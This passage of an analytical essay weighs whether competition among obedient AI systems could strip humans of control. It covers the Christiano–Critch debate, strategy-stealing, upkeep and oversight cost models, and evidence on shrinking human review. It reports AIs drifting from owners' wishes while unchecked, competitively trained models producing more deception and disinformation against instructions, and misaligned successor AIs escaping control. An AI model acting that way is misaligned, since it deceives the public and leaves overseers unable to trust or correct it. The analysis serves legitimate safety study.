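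Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil's political effect changed during the long period Haber and Menaldo studied. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took most of the profit from oil in many producing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry, and prices soared. When Andersen and Ross allowed for this break in the same data, they found that oil had hindered moves to democracy since about 1980. This suggests that a valuable resource does political harm when the money goes directly to the government. Income from AI might do the same if governments owned the systems or taxed them heavily.

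Existing institutions also matter a great deal. *The Intelligence Curse* cites a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not. Norway was a stable democracy with an honest bureaucracy long before it found oil, and its sovereign wealth fund now holds more than $300,000 for each citizen. Most of the countries leading in AI are also established democracies, though China is not. But about 70 per cent of the Norwegian state's revenue still comes from other sources, and Norwegians staff its ministries, police and army. Norway shows that a democracy can handle a windfall while it still needs its citizens, which is much easier than continuing to serve them when it doesn't.

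In Qatar, roughly nine in ten residents are foreigners, who do nearly all the work in the private sector but cannot vote and can be deported. Citizens, whose labour the economy hardly needs, get free health care and secure government jobs. So being needed as workers doesn't guarantee people good treatment if they are easy to replace, and a government doesn't always neglect citizens whose work it could do without. The ruling family may still want its citizens' loyalty, partly because it can't rely on foreigners to defend its rule, but an automated police force would weaken that motive too.

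### People the state already does without

Pensioners neither work nor fight, yet they receive a large part of public spending in rich countries. If governments served only the people they needed, pensions should have been among the first things they cut. Supporters of the argument reply that workers protect pensioners, because workers have parents, expect to grow old themselves, and could strike or vote out a government that let the elderly starve. The same reply applies to children and people too disabled to work.

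This explains well why pensions are safe today, but it makes full automation look worse. If hardly anyone worked, pensioners could no longer rely on a large group of people whom the state needs to protect them. Pensioners and everyone else could still vote, and a government that obeyed the law would have to respond. Their protection would then depend on whether rights can survive after the original reason for granting them has gone.

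States have often served citizens they did not need, at least as soldiers. In the United States, 18-year-olds gained the vote in 1971, during the Vietnam War, partly on the argument that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote. The draft ended two years later, and they kept the vote. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has remained a democracy. A democracy can therefore stop depending on its citizens in one way without taking away the rights that this dependence helped them win. Dependence probably helped create many political rights but was not enough on its own.

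No state has yet stopped depending on its citizens in every way at once, so we can't tell from history whether some dependence is needed to keep rights. Replacing human soldiers and police with machines would probably be the most dangerous step, because elections and court rulings depend on somebody being willing to enforce them against the government. An established democracy that automated its economy but kept control of armed force divided among many people would have a fair chance of preserving its citizens' rights. A dictatorship with automated police would have little reason to grant its citizens any rights.

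## If every AI serves its owner, how could the owners lose control?

A dictator with automated police may treat people terribly, but a person is still in charge. The same should be true of an automated company. If its AI does what the shareholders want, they only have to decide how to use the proceeds and don't need to work or even understand the business. The displacement argument needs an explanation of how such owners could lose control, and its critics doubt there is one.

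Christiano raised this objection in 2021 in the comments on Critch's production web post, published on 31 March that year. Critch answered him at length, and several other researchers joined in.

### Why would an obedient company neglect its shareholders?

Critch had written that each company in the web was, loosely speaking, maximising production in its industry. Christiano asked why a company would have that goal if its AI was aligned with the shareholders, who want production only for what it gets them. An aligned firm would automate fully, trade with the other automated firms and produce as efficiently as they did, but it would then pay out the proceeds, or reinvest them for as long as the shareholders wished. Similarly, competition among people today helps to explain why they work and save so much, but it doesn't determine what they finally do with the money.

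Christiano also asked why the board members in the story would be left guessing about their companies' aims when an aligned chief executive would explain them. If food and oxygen ran short while the factories still had plenty of electricity, AI systems that served people would work just as hard to secure food and oxygen.

Carl Shulman, another AI risk researcher, applied the same reasoning to governments. Honest AI advisers would warn leaders that the automated economy was about to kill them. Powerful states have regulated companies and invaded small countries for much weaker reasons.

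Critch replied that by this stage the board would have told its AI to stop asking. In his account, the AI chief executive at first meets regularly with the board, which corrects its course. But the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them, even after the AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would prefer that all the companies slow down together, but they fail to arrange it, perhaps partly because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

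This is a bargaining failure. Suppose two rival firms each choose whether to keep their meetings. One firm's annual profit, in millions of dollars, depends on both choices.

| | Rival keeps its meetings | Rival drops its meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps its meetings | 10 | 4 |
| Firm drops its meetings | 12 | 6 |

The firm earns 2 million more by dropping its meetings, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both drop their meetings and earn 6 million instead of 10 million. Obedient AI doesn't prevent this, because each board gets what it asked for.

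However, the shareholders still receive 6 million each year. Competition has cost them money, but they haven't lost control of the firm. Critch's ending also requires the AI to drift away from what the board wants while nobody is checking, and Christiano would not call such an AI aligned.

### How aligned is "aligned"?

Christiano thinks the production web describes a failure of alignment, because its AIs behave in ways that alignment research exists to prevent. His central examples of misalignment include an AI that keeps its owner happy with each decision while moving further and further from what the owner really wants, and one that takes the owner's property and returns it only if the owner checks every day.

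Critch objected that Christiano was treating alignment as all or nothing, when research will only make systems more aligned, not perfectly aligned. Even a very small error rate matters over enough decisions. If an AI makes the right decision 99.99 per cent of the time, its chance of making 10,000 decisions without a mistake is about 37 per cent, and its chance of making a million is practically zero.

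That calculation is alarming only if mistakes are permanent. Human employees make mistakes all the time, and most companies survive because someone notices and corrects them. A mostly aligned AI would presumably look for its own mistakes and tell its owner about them. Critch acknowledged that systems close enough to perfect alignment might correct themselves this way, but he doubted that many would be that close.

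Another participant suggested that the two were picturing different amounts of work in checking the AI. If a small team could do it in a couple of days, the AI would be only slightly misaligned, and competition would be the main reason for skipping the check. Weaker competition and good supervision might then keep the AI safe indefinitely. But if each check took a large share of the effort spent training the AI, fixing the AI itself would make more sense.

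Christiano also thought the story conflicted with Critch's earlier claim that companies would solve alignment for commercial reasons, since its boards choose less reliable systems and eventually can't collect any profit. Critch answered that companies need AI reliable enough to give them an advantage over their rivals, which is a lower standard than keeping humanity safe. Companies have often ignored pollution that harmed other people, so his answer is convincing for harm to outsiders, but less so when the victims are the owners.

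Critch then offered a version in which the AI stays obedient and the people change. Two cultures, A and B, both want to preserve human values. A group that cares mainly about power and efficiency emerges within A, and its companies make A richer. By the time A threatens B, A's leaders can no longer suppress the group, so B lets a similar group grow. The technology always serves its users, but they care less and less about whether humanity survives.

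Christiano asked why the ruthless group would win, since people who want human flourishing can also invest their money and wait. Critch suggested that these people would often invest in the ruthless group's companies or copy them, and that people with simple, shared aims find it easier to work together. But the companies in Critch's story compete with one another. In Christiano's example of American and Chinese widget manufacturers, an American firm that gave its best methods to Chinese firms would lose money, so competition would select against such cooperation. Critch gave no concrete example of how the firms would overcome this, which leaves a gap in his account.

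They did not reach agreement. During the discussion, Critch estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that rival cultures would gradually give up control until humanity died out, and at most about a 3 per cent chance that a single power would take over.

### Would aligned AIs find a way to cooperate?

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, gave a different reason to doubt that bargaining would fail. She accepted that several AI systems, each aligned with a different owner, might reach an outcome that was bad for all of them. But she argued that an owner with a capable, obedient AI could ask it to design a more cooperative one. An AI would also have a reason to make itself more cooperative if it saw even a small chance that its rivals would do the same.

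The two firms show why a small chance could be enough. Suppose one firm's AI promises to keep the meetings if, and only if, it can verify that its rival is keeping them too. If the rival refuses, both firms drop their meetings and earn 6 million, as before. If the rival accepts, both earn 10 million. The firm risks almost nothing by making the offer, but the offer works only if each AI can check what the other will actually do. Kosoy thought the subject needed more research, but found it plausible that aligning each AI with its user would make cooperation between them fairly easy.

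Torges takes the opposite view in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*. He argues that aligning AI systems is not enough to prevent catastrophic bargaining failures between them, and that people can't safely leave the problem to the systems. He thinks the developers are better placed to solve it than the later, more far-sighted AI systems.

Owners could lose control if their AI systems make threats before they have learned to cooperate. A contributor to the discussion of Critch's post described a scenario in which two governments hand military decisions to AI because they overestimate its skill. Both AIs try throughout to do what is best for their own side, but each commits itself to retaliate automatically and persuades its government in good faith that this is the safest policy. Some event then triggers the commitments, and the war moves too fast for anyone to stop it.

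Shulman doubted that governments would hand over such decisions completely and irreversibly. He also thought an AI powerful enough to be in charge of nuclear weapons could foresee the danger and warn people. The other contributor replied that leaders might see an AI perform well at many tasks and wrongly assume it was good at this one too. The success rates of OpenAI's research agents show that current AI is uneven in this way. Shulman's answer is therefore more convincing for AI that is good at everything than for the first systems armies might trust.

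### Can good owners copy ruthless ones?

Christiano's confidence depends partly on an idea from his earlier essay *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He supposes that unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and people the other 99 per cent. If the people divide into 99 equal groups, each group has as much as the AI. If each group can also do whatever the AI does, all 100 parties should do equally well on average, and people should keep 99 per cent of the influence over the future.

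The assumption is that whatever strategy an unaligned AI uses to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size can use an equivalent one to gain similar influence. The influence must also be flexible, so that people can decide later how to use it. Making money is the simplest case. If the unaligned AI profits from a certain trade, a group's aligned AI can make the same kind of trade and pay the profit into the group's account.

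Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. He considers failed alignment the most important, but several of the others could apply even if every AI obeyed its owner. A minority that didn't mind destroying the world could threaten to do so unless it got half of everything, and a majority that wanted to live couldn't credibly make the same threat. A rival with no people to protect could threaten to release a plague. Competitors might also differ in how much they spend on the present rather than on gaining influence. If the holder of 1 per cent of resources spends everything on gaining influence and the holders of the other 99 per cent spend only a tenth of what they have on it, the minority accounts for about 9 per cent of the total effort.

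Christiano also considers institutions that pursue aims of their own, which is close to the fear behind the production web. A company with 10,000 employees may be smarter than any one person, but it uses most of its influence to pay wages and dividends. He thinks companies still have much less power than people to pursue their own aims, and that they behave badly mainly because influential people want the money. He concludes that the strategy-stealing assumption isn't strictly true but is a good enough approximation to work with. A large majority can also stop a minority from doing something dangerous instead of copying its strategy.

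Wei Dai, who commented on the essay, was less confident, arguing that people make mistakes about their own interests and that an AI that respects their wishes may have to go along with those mistakes. People may also reject a good strategy because it is too subtle for them to understand. An obedient AI could then lose to one that nobody restrains. Christiano replied that the owner could give broad instructions, such as to make money and keep the owner in control of the company and its profits. An AI that understood these instructions well would not need approval for every step. It would also avoid letting the owner lose control, a safeguard that Critch's board failed to secure.

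Critch's boards all want the race to end, so an agreement would help them all. But it wouldn't solve what Carlsmith considers a harder problem, which is that good values may themselves be a handicap. An unscrupulous owner's AI might lie, break promises and cause great suffering to win, which a scrupulous owner's AI won't do. An owner who stops to consider whether a plan is right could also lose to one who doesn't. Carlsmith's extreme case is a competitor that values growth for its own sake and has no reason to accept a limit on it.

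Liberal democracies have competed well for about a century, which is somewhat reassuring, but Carlsmith considers this a small sample from which to judge every possible political system. If both sides' machines are obedient, a scrupulous owner who loses will lose to another person. That could be terrible, but a human would still be in control. Machines would replace the winner only if the winner wanted that or later made a mistake.

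### Two teams

A defender of *Gradual Disempowerment* proposed a simple model in which the winning side mistakenly gives up control. Two teams of humans and AI systems compete, and whichever has more power at the end of a week survives. The people in team A ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The people in team B ask for the same, but on condition that they stay in charge. The defender predicts that team A survives but its people no longer have any power.

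A critic questioned the rule that only one team survives, because a slightly weaker company or country usually survives too. He also changed the request, so that B's people ask their AI to make them, rather than the team, as powerful as possible. A truly aligned AI could then compete exactly as A's does and still let the people decide how to use what it wins. Keeping them alive would take only a small fraction of its resources, so B would have almost a 50 per cent chance of winning even if the winner took everything.

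The result changes if alignment is unfinished. Suppose either team could be ahead by up to three months, with every lead equally likely. B pauses for a month to work on alignment, which has a 50 per cent chance of success. B stays ahead only if it began with a lead of more than a month, which has a probability of one in three. The alignment work must also succeed, so B's chance of winning with its people in control falls from one in two to one in six. The critic attributes this drop to the unsolved alignment problem and to A's indifference, so he doesn't count it as gradual disempowerment.

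Much depends on whether safety work delays B once or repeatedly. The critic expects that a single effort will produce AI that can align its own successors. The defender expects the delays to continue, partly because people also need evidence that an AI is aligned. Even if a new system is perfectly aligned, its owner can't know this without extensive tests, and a rival who skips them will release its system sooner.

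An obedient AI might tell its owner that it can build a more powerful successor with a 90 per cent chance of being aligned. The owner fears losing to a rival and accepts. If the owner takes the same gamble with each new generation, the chance that all of them are aligned is 59 per cent after five generations and 35 per cent after ten. This is the most convincing way for an owner with an obedient AI to lose control, because the AI gives honest advice and the owner understands the risk. Competition explains why anyone would build the AI that escapes control, but the owner still loses control because that AI is misaligned.

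*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* reaches a similar judgement on the wider argument. It accepts that people might lose power without any AI deliberately seeking it, but argues that these routes still depend on misaligned AI and are much less worrying than AI that seeks power. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* has said that he is interested in the subject in large part because he believes gradual disempowerment makes a takeover more likely.

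### Does competition make AI less honest?

Safety would require giving up more over time if training AI to beat its rivals also made it less trustworthy. Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University tested whether such training has that effect in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). The title comes from Scott Alexander's use of Moloch, a god who demanded child sacrifice, as a name for competition that makes everyone give up what they value.

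El and Zou trained small language models to write sales pitches for products, campaign messages for political candidates and social media posts about the news. Other language models played the customers, voters and readers, and chose between competing messages. Training then made the small models more likely to produce the kind of message that had won. In one version, they also learned to predict what the audience would think of each message. El and Zou highlighted the following changes.

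| Task | Competitive gain | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Winning elections | 4.9% larger share of the vote | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Attracting readers | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour |

These are relative increases. Disinformation in social media posts nearly tripled, but that doesn't mean most posts contained any. The models became less honest even though they were instructed to stay truthful. The simulated audience preferred some messages that happened to be false or exaggerated, and the models learned to write more of them, although nobody had rewarded lying as such.

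Real markets might punish dishonesty more than this experiment did, because customers return bad products, newspapers investigate candidates, and regulators fine companies. The simulated readers could only choose between two messages. The experiment also doesn't show that the models had to lie to win, since a different training method might have produced honest messages that worked equally well.

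The results matter to the displacement argument mainly because they show how a company could lose alignment it already had. A company that wanted honest marketing but trained its model on sales figures could end up with a model that disobeyed it. This supports Critch's view that alignment slips as firms compete. It doesn't answer Christiano, because the resulting model ignores its instructions and is therefore misaligned by his definition. A firmly aligned AI would warn the company about the effects of such training before the training began. If the company cared only about sales, the deceptive model might be serving its owner well at the customers' expense.

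### Would owning capital protect people?

Suppose AI is aligned and people live on the returns from shares, land and machines. A sceptical reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* asked how the shareholders would lose their purchasing power. He could imagine a dictator or a few rich people taking control, but not a plausible series of steps that ended with everyone poor and the machines in charge. One of the paper's co-authors replied that he knew very little about what the companies he owned shares in were doing, and that many chief executives don't understand most of what happens in their own. The sceptic answered that companies still serve their shareholders reasonably well. Investors don't need to understand a business as long as auditors, courts and other investors can catch managers who steal from it, and aligned AI should make better auditors.

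The AI researcher Beren Millidge disagrees in "Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment" (2025). He compares future human owners to the landed aristocracy at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who held most of the wealth and much of the political power. Owning land did not guarantee the aristocrats a large share of industrial capital, and they lost ground to the people who built and ran the new industries.

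Britain's experience fits this fairly well. Cheap American grain reduced the rents of many estates from the 1870s, Parliament introduced a heavier tax on inheritances in 1894, and the House of Lords lost its power to block budgets in 1911. But the landowners' decline took generations, and some families that owned land in cities or invested in industry are still extremely rich, so it was much closer to relative disempowerment than to ruin.

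Obedient AI also differs from the factory owners, who wanted wealth for themselves and could legally own it. An AI that serves its owner does not want wealth for itself, and the law need not allow it to own anything. It could also invest an idle heir's money as skilfully as anyone else's, so the heir would not need any talent for business. Millidge's comparison is more worrying if the AI managers have aims of their own, or if a few people own the best AI while everyone else owns assets that lose their value.

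A company's AI might also serve the company rather than its owners. Another participant in the 2021 discussion pointed out that raising the share price isn't the same as benefiting the shareholders. If a chemical company increases its value by poisoning a river, shareholders who live beside the river may be richer but worse off. A defender of *Gradual Disempowerment* argued that today's leaders serve their institutions as well as themselves. A prime minister or chief executive gets money and status, and in return helps the state or company grow. An AI that learned its job from such an organisation's records might learn to put growth before anyone's welfare.

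The critic of the two-team model doubted that powerful people would accept this, because they would want AI that represented them personally and would ask it whether a proposed change might make them lose their power. Shareholders can also vote to change how a company works. These are good reasons to expect large shareholders to protect themselves, since they don't need anyone else's agreement. Someone with a few shares in a pension fund has much less influence over the company's AI.

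Owners also depend on a government to enforce their property rights. A state under military pressure might seize factories, or tax their owners so heavily that little remains. The owners' AI could obey them completely and still be unable to stop the army's AI, which would obey the state. An owner can therefore lose everything even when every AI serves its owner, though in this case control passes to a government run by people.

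The critic claimed only that some humans would keep control and could cheaply support everyone else, so he accepted that most people should not find his argument reassuring. The richest tenth of American households already own well over four-fifths of the shares that households hold, and billions of people around the world own none. AI that served its owners perfectly would give those people no power of their own, so their safety would depend on how the owners and their governments chose to treat them.

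## How much would it cost a competitor to keep people alive and in charge?

An owner or government that chose to look after everyone else would need resources that a more ruthless rival could put into new factories. Premise 2, that competitors who keep people in their roles fall behind, depends on the size of this handicap, which has two parts. Upkeep cost is what a competitor spends on keeping people alive and well instead of reinvesting it. Oversight cost is the speed or performance it loses by keeping people in its decisions. A competitor can have one without the other. A country might feed its citizens well but let machines decide everything, or keep a few people in charge of the machines while the rest go hungry.

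### Feeding people during a race

Shulman argued in 2012 that caring about welfare need not slow a competitor down much. He imagined two civilisations spreading through empty space, one that wants to fill star systems with happy people and another that only wants to expand. The first can expand almost as fast as the second if it waits to create those people until it has reached the most distant galaxies it can. Until then, its probes only have to carry an instruction to create them later. A probe that can copy itself already needs an enormous amount of data, so the extra instruction might slow it by one part in a trillion. At that rate, the first civilisation would be a hundredth of a light year behind after the second had travelled 10 billion light years.

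Christiano cited this argument in his 2021 exchange with Critch, who believed that competitors who reinvest everything will displace those who don't. Christiano thought this would happen far too slowly to matter. In his example, someone saves 95 per cent of their income when the average is 99 per cent. He said that person's share of the world would have fallen by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. (If growth is proportional to saving, the fall is closer to a third.) Taxes usually take much more than that from people who save heavily, and wars take even more.

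Critch agreed that supporting people would cost very little in the long run. He worried about the early years of the race, when a group that ignored human values might gain a series of advantages that were each too small to alarm a regulator but added up to a large one.

Shulman's argument is also weakest in the early years, because people have to eat during the race, whereas an instruction can be carried out a billion years later. The critic who revised the two-team model estimated that feeding everyone costs about 1 per cent of world output. Someone replied that food is a low bar, and that letting people live as comfortably as they do now would take closer to 100 per cent. That is too high, because part of today's output already goes into new machines and buildings, and households consume only a little over half. Bare survival would therefore take roughly 1 per cent of today's output, and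 something like present living standards roughly 60 per cent.

A simple model shows how much difference this makes. Two countries start with the same output, Y0. Each unit of output that a country reinvests raises its annual output by r units a year. The ruthless country reinvests everything, so its output after t years is Y0e^(rt). The humane country first spends a fixed amount U each year on its people, so its output grows as

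dY/dt = r(Y − U), which gives Y = U + (Y0 − U)e^(rt).

As time passes, the ruthless country's output settles at Y0/(Y0 − U) times the humane country's.

| Upkeep as a share of initial output | Rival's relative output after it doubles once | After it doubles three times | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.01 |
| 5% | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 2.11 | 2.5 |

If output doubles every year, upkeep that starts at 5 per cent of the humane country's output eventually leaves it about four weeks behind its rival, and upkeep that starts at 60 per cent leaves it about 16 months behind. The delay stops growing because upkeep stays the same while output rises. By the time the rival's output has doubled ten times, the 60 per cent share has fallen to about 0.15 per cent.

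If people instead demand a constant share of output, the rival's lead grows without limit. With a 5 per cent share, the lead doubles only after 20 doublings of the rival's output. By then, people in the humane country would be consuming about 500,000 times as much as at the start, far more than upkeep requires. With a 60 per cent share, the lead doubles in less than two doublings of the rival's output. A country that kept today's split between consumption and investment would therefore fall behind quickly, while one that promised its people today's standard of living would suffer a large but limited setback.

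People's fixed need for land could take up a constant share of output, because land becomes more valuable as everything else becomes plentiful. If scarce resources such as land earned a tenth of all income, as Korinek and Suh assumed, people who occupied 5 per cent of them would reduce output by roughly 0.5 per cent, however large the economy became. But a rival that didn't support people would have to double its output 200 times to double its lead, and no economy on Earth could grow that much.

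The model leaves out war, which could come before the rival's lead levels off. With 60 per cent upkeep and output that doubles every year, the rival has twice the humane country's output within three years and might then attack or make threats. The final lead of 2.5 to 1 is smaller than America's advantage over Japan in aircraft production during the Second World War, but it would still be dangerous for a country without nuclear weapons or a strong ally. Christiano thought war between blocs with different savings rates was one of the most likely ways this competition could do harm.

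Shulman pointed out in the same discussion that the leading powers start out so far ahead of smaller rivals that they could spend heavily on keeping people alive and in charge and still keep their lead. By the figures he gave, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion. If the larger bloc spent 60 per cent of its initial output on people and the smaller one spent nothing, the larger bloc would still have about 14 per cent more left.

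A rival that spends nothing on people is also an extreme case. Most governments have citizens they want to keep alive, and in the early years they would need many of them as workers. Spending on people puts a country behind only if its rival spends less. If one country spends 40 per cent of its initial output on people and the other spends 60 per cent, the first country's lead settles at 1.5, instead of the 2.5 it would reach if it spent nothing.

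But protecting people could easily cost more than feeding them. Carlsmith lists the need to protect frail human bodies among the ways good values could be a handicap. Keeping eight billion people safe from an engineered plague might require filtered air, stockpiles and constant testing, none of which Shulman's instruction in a probe needs.

### Who pays for the upkeep?

A company that employs people it doesn't need is at a much bigger disadvantage than a country that feeds them. The person who objected to the 1 per cent estimate compared two firms that each spend $10,000 a month on workers. One spends $5,000 on a single human and $5,000 on five AI workers, while the other spends it all on ten AI workers. Investors will prefer the second firm, which can cut its prices and eventually drive the first one out of business.

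The critic accepted that people might soon lose their jobs but pointed out that they don't need jobs to stay alive. A government could tax both firms equally and give the money to the people they no longer employ, and neither firm would gain an advantage. The other participant noticed that this moves the problem to countries, because a country that paid its citizens an income might lose to one that didn't. But the model above applies to competition between countries, and the handicap it gives is modest as long as the income starts small relative to output and doesn't rise in step with it.

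### Keeping people in the decisions

The burden of oversight is harder to reduce, because oversight takes time as well as money. Suppose people must do a share h of the work and AI does the rest s times faster than people could. The whole job then runs 1/(h + (1 − h)/s) times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much extra processors can speed up a program when some steps must run one after another.

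If AI is 100 times faster than people and people do 1 per cent of the work, the whole job runs about 50 times faster than if people did all of it. If people do 5 per cent, it runs about 17 times faster. A rival that left people out would run 100 times faster, which is twice as fast as a competitor that kept 1 per cent of the work for people and six times as fast as one that kept 5 per cent. The gap grows as AI gets faster. If AI were 1,000 times faster than people, a competitor that kept 1 per cent of the work for them would run at only an eleventh of its rival's speed.

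Many physical processes can't speed up that much. Even the fastest new factories take about six months to build, so a two-week human review of the plans would add less than a tenth to the time, or nothing if it happened while builders were preparing the site. Oversight slows a competitor most in software, finance, research and combat, where machines can act within seconds.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies Amdahl's reasoning to work that people delegate to AI. Somebody has to explain whatever the AI can't guess about what they want, divide the work into manageable pieces, check the results and correct mistakes. In Liang's model, all four take effort in proportion to the size of the task. More capable AI reduces the effort per decision, but doubling the size of the task still roughly doubles the total effort. In one simulation, human effort fell from 1.05 units per decision when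 the AI could guess none of the person's wishes to 0.06 units when it guessed them correctly 99 per cent of the time. Checking accounted for 0.05 of those 0.06 units, because in the model an AI that understands its owner better needs less instruction but just as much checking.

If Liang is right, oversight takes a constant share of output. An economy that doubled every year would need twice as many overseers every year, or overseers who could each cover twice as much, and it would soon run out of people. Liang describes some ways around this. A computer can check a mathematical proof or run a program's tests, so the human effort needn't grow with the task. One broad instruction may settle thousands of smaller decisions, and an AI that learned during a task would need less and less explanation.

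Reliability also affects how often people have to check an AI's work, because small error rates add up over many steps. If an AI gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, people have to check every 22 steps to keep at least an 80 per cent chance that every step since the last check was right. At 99.9 per cent reliability, they could wait 223 steps. Each additional nine of reliability therefore cuts the number of checks about tenfold, though Liang cites the view that each one takes as much engineering effort as the last.

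Present systems need far more than 1 per cent human involvement. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a comparison of two AI systems that were almost equally accurate on their own. To make the results 76 per cent reliable, people had to review 29.6 per cent of one system's work and 39.2 per cent of the other's. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would have missed most of the difference in supervision costs.

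### Ways to make oversight cheaper

Firms can save time by checking only a sample of an AI's work. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives a rule for when a firm can safely stop reviewing one kind of work. If the firm can tolerate an error rate of q, it should first audit about 3/q examples and find no errors. An error rate of 1 per cent requires 300 clean audits, which is easy for a company that handles thousands of invoices, but an error rate of one in a million requires 3 million. No government could audit 3 million real decisions about whether to launch a missile, so sampling helps least where a single mistake would be catastrophic. The audits also have to cover the same kind of task, and a major update to the AI might mean starting again.

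Skipping checks without such evidence can lose more time than it saves. In an experiment in the same paper, some reviewers were told that the drafts they were checking had an error rate of 3 per cent, when the real rate was 30 per cent. They looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5 per cent of cases. Reviewers who were told the real rate always looked something up and let no wrong figures through. By the experiment's accounting, misplaced trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes later. Competition would discourage this sort of carelessness, provided that the consequences reached the firm soon enough for it to notice.

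Reviewing decisions afterwards removes almost all the delay, but it works only if somebody can undo the mistakes. A bank can reverse a payment and a software company can restore yesterday's version of its program, but nobody can recall a missile that has landed. A competitor could therefore let AI act freely on anything reversible and require human approval for the rest, which would probably be a small share of all decisions. It is hard to tell in advance which decisions are reversible, since a long series of reversible steps can add up to something irreversible, such as an economy that can no longer function without its AI managers.

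The third option is to let AI do most of the checking. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, uses an AI reviewer for actions that its fixed rules don't cover. The reviewer blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it sees and explains why to the AI that proposed them, which can often find a safer way to proceed. In this mode, users are interrupted in only about 7 per cent of conversations. If the reviewer is good at picking out the dangerous cases, people can focus their limited attention on those. But somebody still has to test how well it picks them out, which the interruption rate doesn't measure.

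*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) documents this change at a software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers to double their output with AI within a year. The number of proposed code changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of changes that human reviewers looked at fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which they left a written comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Human review declined because there were too many changes to read, without anyone at the company having to decide that human judgement was unimportant.

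The company didn't obviously suffer for it. Engineers reversed no larger a share of changes than before, and the company nearly met its output target ten months after the announcement. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that reversals are a crude measure that misses many defects. The result can support either side of the argument. Perhaps most of the old human review was unnecessary, in which case oversight requires less work than it seems to. Or the company may be accumulating problems that nobody has noticed, because fewer people now understand the code.

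*The End of Code Review* (2026) already argues that people should stop inspecting code because AI now does it better, and calls the delay from human review "an increasingly unacceptable tax". It reports that developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 per cent of their working hours on review. By Amdahl's law, if AI did everything else 100 times faster and people kept reviewing at the old pace, the whole process would run only six to nine times faster. A firm in that position would face great pressure to cut human review.

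People also give up oversight for reasons other than competition. The Decoder's article *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on research by Anthropic, which found that new users of Anthropic's coding agent automatically approve everything it does in about 20 per cent of sessions. Experienced users do so more often, apparently because they have come to trust the agent.

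### What the overseers lose

These calculations assume that the human share of the work is real oversight by people who understand each decision and could stop it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising AI wears down the abilities it requires, because people who approve one request after another stop paying attention, and people who no longer do the work lose the skill to judge it. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this problem an irony of automation. The better an automated system is, the less prepared its operator is for its rare failures.

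People can also mistakenly feel in control. In an experiment described in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 36 people supervising a coding agent were confident in its work but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the general problem "oversight saturation" and notes that it can begin long before anything visibly goes wrong.

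Mitchell and colleagues recommend remedies such as rotating overseers to keep them alert, training them to recognise fatigue, adding deliberate pauses and giving them regular practice at the underlying work. Without such measures, a competitor could pay for oversight and get very little of it. These measures all take time or money, so an estimate of the cost of oversight has to include them as well as the minutes people spend clicking "approve".

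Keeping people in charge would cost much less if they supervised an AI's aims instead of its actions, as Christiano proposed with his broad instructions. A minister doesn't read every letter that a department sends, and an owner who only asked for an honest report once a month would hardly slow an AI down. This works well if the AI deserves the trust, but an army that approves everything in a zone is relying on a broad instruction too. Whether people stay in control under such an instruction depends on the AI following its spirit. The cost of oversight therefore comes mostly from not being sure that alignment has worked, and proof that it had would save a competitor far more than faster reviewers would.

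### Rivals that only want to grow

In the upkeep model, a fixed cost matters less and less as an economy grows. That might be false if a rival could turn every bit of resources into an advantage. Carlsmith calls the values of such a rival "locust-like", because it wants only to consume resources and expand as fast as possible. It might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. Even an AI that cared only about making paperclips would object, since it would want the galaxy for paperclips. Two competitors that both had a use for galaxies could agree to stop wasting them, but a rival with locust-like values would refuse, both to stop and to limit its weapons, because the waste is part of what it wants.

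*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) explains how selection could produce this behaviour among settlers who started out with other values. Hanson assumes that settlers want different things and that nobody can enforce ownership of an unsettled star system, so whoever arrives first gets it. If each frontier colony can send out enough ships to found two more, some colony will use part of that surplus to travel faster instead, and its descendants will pull ahead and become the new frontier. This can repeat until each frontier colony only just replaces itself and everything else goes into speed. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that consumes the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

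Selection takes many generations to change settlers' values. *Space races* points out that Hanson's settlers make short hops, whereas ships that could cross great distances in one journey would settle the universe in few generations and leave much less room for competition to change their values. Hanson also left out property rights and most forms of coordination between colonies. A decade later, his *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) made the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period.

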